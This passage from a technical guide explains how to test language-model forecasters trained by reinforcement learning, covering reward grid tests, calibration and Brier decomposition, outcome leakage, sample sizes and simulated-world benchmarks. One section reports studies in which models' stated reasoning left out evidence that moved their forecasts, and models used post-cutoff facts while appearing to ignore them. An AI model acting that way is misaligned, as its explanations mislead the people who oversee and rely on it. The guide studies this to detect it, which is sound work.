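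Other work is further from this setting. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) adapts a weather model with CRPS and lowers its fair CRPS by about 3 percent for one-day forecasts. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) adds special tokens to a language model so that it can predict a set of quantiles. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) trains language models with reinforcement learning, but its metrics measure only the error of a single predicted number.

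It is also unclear how well language models forecast numbers. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) treated ten repeated runs as samples and found that three language models had better CRPS than three specialized time-series models. Xu and colleagues conclude in their wider survey that the evidence does not establish that language models are better than specialized models at extrapolating number sequences.

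Mantic wrote in March 2026 that it was already training on numerical questions, such as those about economic indicators, but it gave no results. The Brier reward has worked on yes-or-no questions, so for now a developer could start by turning each numeric question into yes-or-no questions at thresholds fixed in advance, then compare a full CRPS reward with this approach.

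## Testing a trained forecaster

A developer can catch most of the faults described so far, but rarely by watching accuracy or the training reward. Accuracy does not measure overconfidence, and an improper reward can rise while the forecasts get worse. Better checks range from tests that need no language model to tests that need thousands of resolved questions, so it makes sense to start with those that need the least compute and data.

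### Before training: events with known probabilities

A few lines of code can test the reward by itself. For each true probability q on a grid, the code computes the expected reward, q·r(p, 1) + (1 − q)·r(p, 0), for every report p, where r is the reward exactly as the training code calculates it. The report with the highest expected reward should be q. The test exposes capped penalties, floors on the outcome's probability and nonlinear transformations of the score. The grid should include values such as 0.2 percent, because a floor matters only near 0 and 1.

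Finding faults in the optimizer requires a training run, and the 20-category simulation by Bereket and Leskovec is a good template. Its toy model can stand in for the language model, but everything else should be the real code, including the advantage calculation, clipping and KL penalty. After training, the average reported probability in each category should match that category's true rate. Adding an unusable answer to the toy model's options shows whether it learns to refuse.

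A short run with the real language model can then test the prompt and the code that reads the answer. The questions could be about the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 70 red and 30 blue balls, with a random draw as the outcome. If the code has swapped yes and no, the model will learn to answer 30 percent.

### During training: spreads, reports and failures

The training log should record the spread of rewards separately for events that happened and events that did not. Under the Brier reward, reported probabilities clustered near 0.2 should produce a spread about four times as large when the event happens as when it does not. The advantages should keep that ratio. If their spread is the same in both cases, a step is dividing by the group's standard deviation, perhaps by default in the training library. If both spreads shrink toward zero, the rollouts are reporting nearly the same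 probability and the model is learning nothing from those questions.

A histogram of reports shows any spikes at 0, 50 or 100 percent. The average report should match the share of events that happen, which was 27.0 percent in the training set of Turtel and colleagues. Over 50 batches of 32 questions, that share would vary by only about 1 percentage point, so an average report of 35 percent would be a clear sign of bias. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score should equal the average of p(1 − p), apart from noise. A clearly higher score means the forecasts are too extreme.

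Developers should report the share of unusable answers separately in the log and in the final results, because the way they score those answers can matter more than the scoring rule used in training. Suppose 4 percent of answers are unusable and the rest have an average Brier score of 0.165. The overall score is 0.165 if the unusable answers are left out, 0.168 if they are counted as forecasts of 50 percent, and 0.198 if they get the worst possible score.

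### After training: questions with no known answer

Test questions should resolve after the last date the model could have learned about. A stated knowledge cutoff is an unreliable guide to that date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, although it could have guessed the date from earlier news. A model can't have learned about events after its release if its weights haven't changed since. A forecaster trained on resolved events may have learned outcomes from after that release, so its test questions should also resolve after the last outcome in its training set.

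*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much questions from before a model's training cutoff can inflate its accuracy. Without a search tool, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2 percent of 120 questions, but only 52.7 percent of those that opened after its cutoff, which implies about 83 percent of the rest. The older questions may also have been easier, but a gap of 30 points is hard to explain that way.

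Telling the model to ignore what it knows is not a substitute for testing it on new questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds that a model can keep facts from after the forecast date out of its reasoning while its Brier scores still benefit from them. Murphy searched reasoning for such facts and likewise warns that finding none does not rule out a leak.

The way someone selects new questions can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on it in 2025 could infer that the answer was no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. The remedy is to choose questions by their scheduled closing date and wait for all of them to close.

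Search tools can also leak later information, even when every article is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only later.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose a model makes 200 forecasts on such questions. It says 90 percent 100 times, and 70 of those events happen. It says 10 percent 100 times, and 30 of those happen. The overall rate is 50 percent, so Murphy's decomposition gives:

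| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3)² | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always forecasting 50 percent would also score 0.25. This model's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit. Changing its 90 percent forecasts to 70 percent and its 10 percent forecasts to 30 percent would lower the score to 0.21, while no such adjustment would improve the constant forecast's score.

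Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favor the less useful one. *Pitfalls* uses the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, including the winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. The second forecaster has a worse calibration error, about 0.01, but a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

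### Reading the recalibration slope

A recalibration curve shows the direction of the error. The usual one is a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the forecast.

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. Forecasts are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1. The intercept measures a general tilt toward yes or no. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.5, events forecast at 50 percent happen 62 percent of the time.

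In the example above, the log odds are 2.20 for 90 percent and 0.85 for 70 percent, so the slope is 0.85/2.20 = 0.39. With 200 independent questions, its standard error is about 0.07, which is small enough to make the overconfidence clear.

A single calibration slope for all questions can hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence about politics and underconfidence about economics. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) avoids this problem in medicine by fitting a separate curve for each diagnosis. This approach requires enough outcomes in each group.

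Developers should test the curve on questions they did not use to fit it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits it on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves. Recalibration lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Most of the untrained models' shortfall therefore came from how they used the probability scale. A developer should compare a trained forecaster with a recalibrated version of the starting model, since fitting two numbers might give much of the same improvement with very little compute.

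### Why calibration error is never quite zero

Expected calibration error adds up the absolute gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, so gaps that arise by chance accumulate instead of cancelling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin of n forecasts near p, the average chance gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table applies this formula to a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

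| Questions | ECE with 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Turtel and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.043 for their log-trained model on 965 questions, which is close to what a perfect forecaster might get.

Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide errors. If events forecast at 55 percent happen 45 percent of the time, and an equal number of events forecast at 65 percent happen 75 percent of the time, a bin containing both groups has a measured error of zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that bins with equal numbers of forecasts give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

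Murphy's reliability term has the same upward bias. The standard correction subtracts f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where f is the observed frequency. In the 200-forecast example, this lowers reliability only from 0.040 to 0.038. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives such a correction for classifiers and notes that meteorologists had already proposed it. For ECE, a developer can repeatedly simulate outcomes from the model's probabilities and check how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the real one.

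### Scoring under other rules

Testing a model with a score other than its training reward helps show whether it became a better forecaster or only adapted to that reward. If the reward was improper by mistake, the same mistake in the test would make the distorted forecasts look best. Even a proper rule gives little weight to some aspect of forecast quality. *Pitfalls* points out that perfect foresight about events with a 5 percent chance can improve the average Brier score on those events by at most 0.0475, less than a modest improvement on coin-flip questions. It recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

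The number of forecasts per question also affects the ranking. When Turtel and colleagues scored one forecast per question instead of pooling five, the Beta(2,8) model narrowly led on both the Brier and log scores.

### How many questions and training runs

Turtel and colleagues had 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes. Treating the forecasts as independent could make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. They drew 965 questions at random with replacement, kept all the forecasts for each one, and calculated the difference between two models on those questions. They repeated this 2,000 times to get the interval. Using the same questions for both models cancels much of the chance variation that affects both. When several questions concern one event, the developer should resample events rather than individual questions, as Ye and colleagues did.

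*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) provides a quick way to plan a test. If two forecasters report p and p′ on a question with true probability q, the difference between their Brier scores has variance 4(p − p′)²·q(1 − q), which is at most (p − p′)². With a typical difference of δ between their forecasts, the standard error over N questions is at most δ/√N. A gap of g is therefore at least two standard errors once

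N = 4δ²/g².

Detecting a score gap of 0.002 between forecasters whose forecasts typically differ by 0.1 takes up to 10,000 questions. A margin of exactly 0.002 once decided a forecasting tournament. The formula treats the set of questions as fixed, so showing that the gap extends to other questions can take more. Turtel and colleagues compare their Brier-trained model with the untrained one, and the interval they report implies a standard error of 0.005. Reducing that to 0.001 would take about 24,000 questions.

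Adding test questions cannot remove the variation between training runs. In the six repeated runs by Turtel and colleagues, runs with the same reward had a standard deviation, s, of about 0.0021 in Brier score. For a gap g between two rewards to equal two standard errors, each reward needs 8s²/g² runs, or about nine when g is 0.002. Even then, the measured gap would reach two standard errors only half the time if the true gap were 0.002, and raising this to 80 percent would roughly double both the runs and the questions. Most developers won't do that much testing, so they should treat differences of 0.002 as ties.

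### Does the reasoning support the number?

Training can damage a model's written reasoning, as it did in the football study, and a good score does not show that the reasoning produced the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested whether it did in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer open-ended forecasting questions. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and compared the responses before and after. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23 percent), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two attempts at the same prompt.

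That figure may overstate the problem. Each probability was an average of only three responses, so some of the shifts could be due to chance, and the measure of change, overlap in wording, can miss one altered sentence. When Sarfati and colleagues added a fabricated article instead, the model usually believed it and cited it. On only 2.5 percent of questions, the article influenced the model but the model did not mention it.

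When a 32-billion-parameter version answered without reasoning, its confidence barely changed, and it gave its usual answer on 67 percent of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. For this model, the reasoning mostly explains a forecast already made.

A second model can grade whether a forecaster's argument fits its probability, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that such grades were close to those of human raters on 170 predictions. But a grader sees only what the forecaster wrote, so it cannot detect an influence that the forecaster left out. Removing evidence and checking whether the forecast changes can reveal such an influence. *Martingale Score* (2025) offers another test that needs no outcomes. If a model weighs evidence fairly, its initial forecast should not predict whether reasoning will raise or lower that forecast. If high initial forecasts usually rise and low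 ones fall, the model's reasoning is biased toward its initial belief.

### Simulated worlds

Each real event has only one outcome, so these tests need many events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about computer simulations. It runs a simulated world to a chosen point, describes its state in a text report and asks the model what will happen next. It then replays the world 1,000 times from that point with different random seeds. The share of replays in which an event happens estimates its true probability q, and a forecast p gets a penalty of (p − q)². One such question can distinguish a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.8, which would take 336 questions about real events.

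The benchmark uses Micropolis, a city simulator based on SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game with five computer-controlled civilizations; and Starsim, an epidemic simulator. Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. The table shows how closely scores followed general ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and how many models beat a simple baseline, usually one built from other simulated worlds.

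| Questions | Correlation with general ability | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, probabilities from 5 to 95 percent | 0.80 | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, rare events | 0.75 | 16 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, probabilities from 5 to 95 percent | 0.18 | 0 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, rare events | 0.34 | 9 of 24 |
| FreeCiv, after learning a new fact | 0.38 | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, infections without a vaccine | 0.75 | 19 of 24 |
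| Starsim, infections with a vaccine | 0.67 | 23 of 23 |

Every model overestimated rare events in Micropolis, with average forecasts of 5 to 30 percent for events whose chance averaged 1.5 percent. Some of this overestimate comes from selecting questions by q. The replays start from the full state of the simulation, but the model sees only the report. Suppose a report fits two hidden states equally well, one with a 2 percent chance of a flood and the other with 18 percent. The honest forecast is 10 percent, but only the first state counts as a rare event, so the forecast looks five times too high. A developer testing calibration should use all the questions.

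The missing information also means that even a perfect forecaster could not reach a penalty of zero. But it doesn't explain all the errors, because a standard set of epidemic equations, using only the report, beat 17 of the 24 models on infections without a vaccine.

At least one fault, setting the 75th percentile too low, also appeared with real data. In FreeCiv, numerical outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8 percent of the time, instead of 25 percent. Historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded them 82.3 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest also training forecasters on simulated worlds, but nobody has tested whether the skill would transfer.

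### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reports run to 0 or 1 | Division by the group's standard deviation, or a capped Brier penalty | Grid test of the reward, then a simulation with centering only |
| Only very rare events get reports of 0 | Floor on the outcome's probability | Grid test at 0.2 percent |
| Simulated reports stay near their starting values | KL penalty or too few updates | Longer simulation with no penalty |
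| Advantages shrink toward zero | Rollouts that all give the same report | Spread of reports within each group |
| Scores are much better on older questions | Memorized or leaked outcomes | Test without search on questions from before and after the model's release |
| Slope below 1 on new questions only | Memorized training outcomes | Slope at earlier points in training |
| Slope above 1 | Flattening reward, leftover caution or averaged forecasts | Grid test, then separate slopes for single and averaged forecasts |
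| Low ECE, but a Brier score no better than the base rate's | Little resolution | Murphy decomposition |
| A small lead disappears in a second run | Variation between runs or too few questions | More seeds and resampling by question |
| The forecast changes but the reasoning does not | Reasoning that does not determine the number | Removal of evidence, and answers without reasoning |
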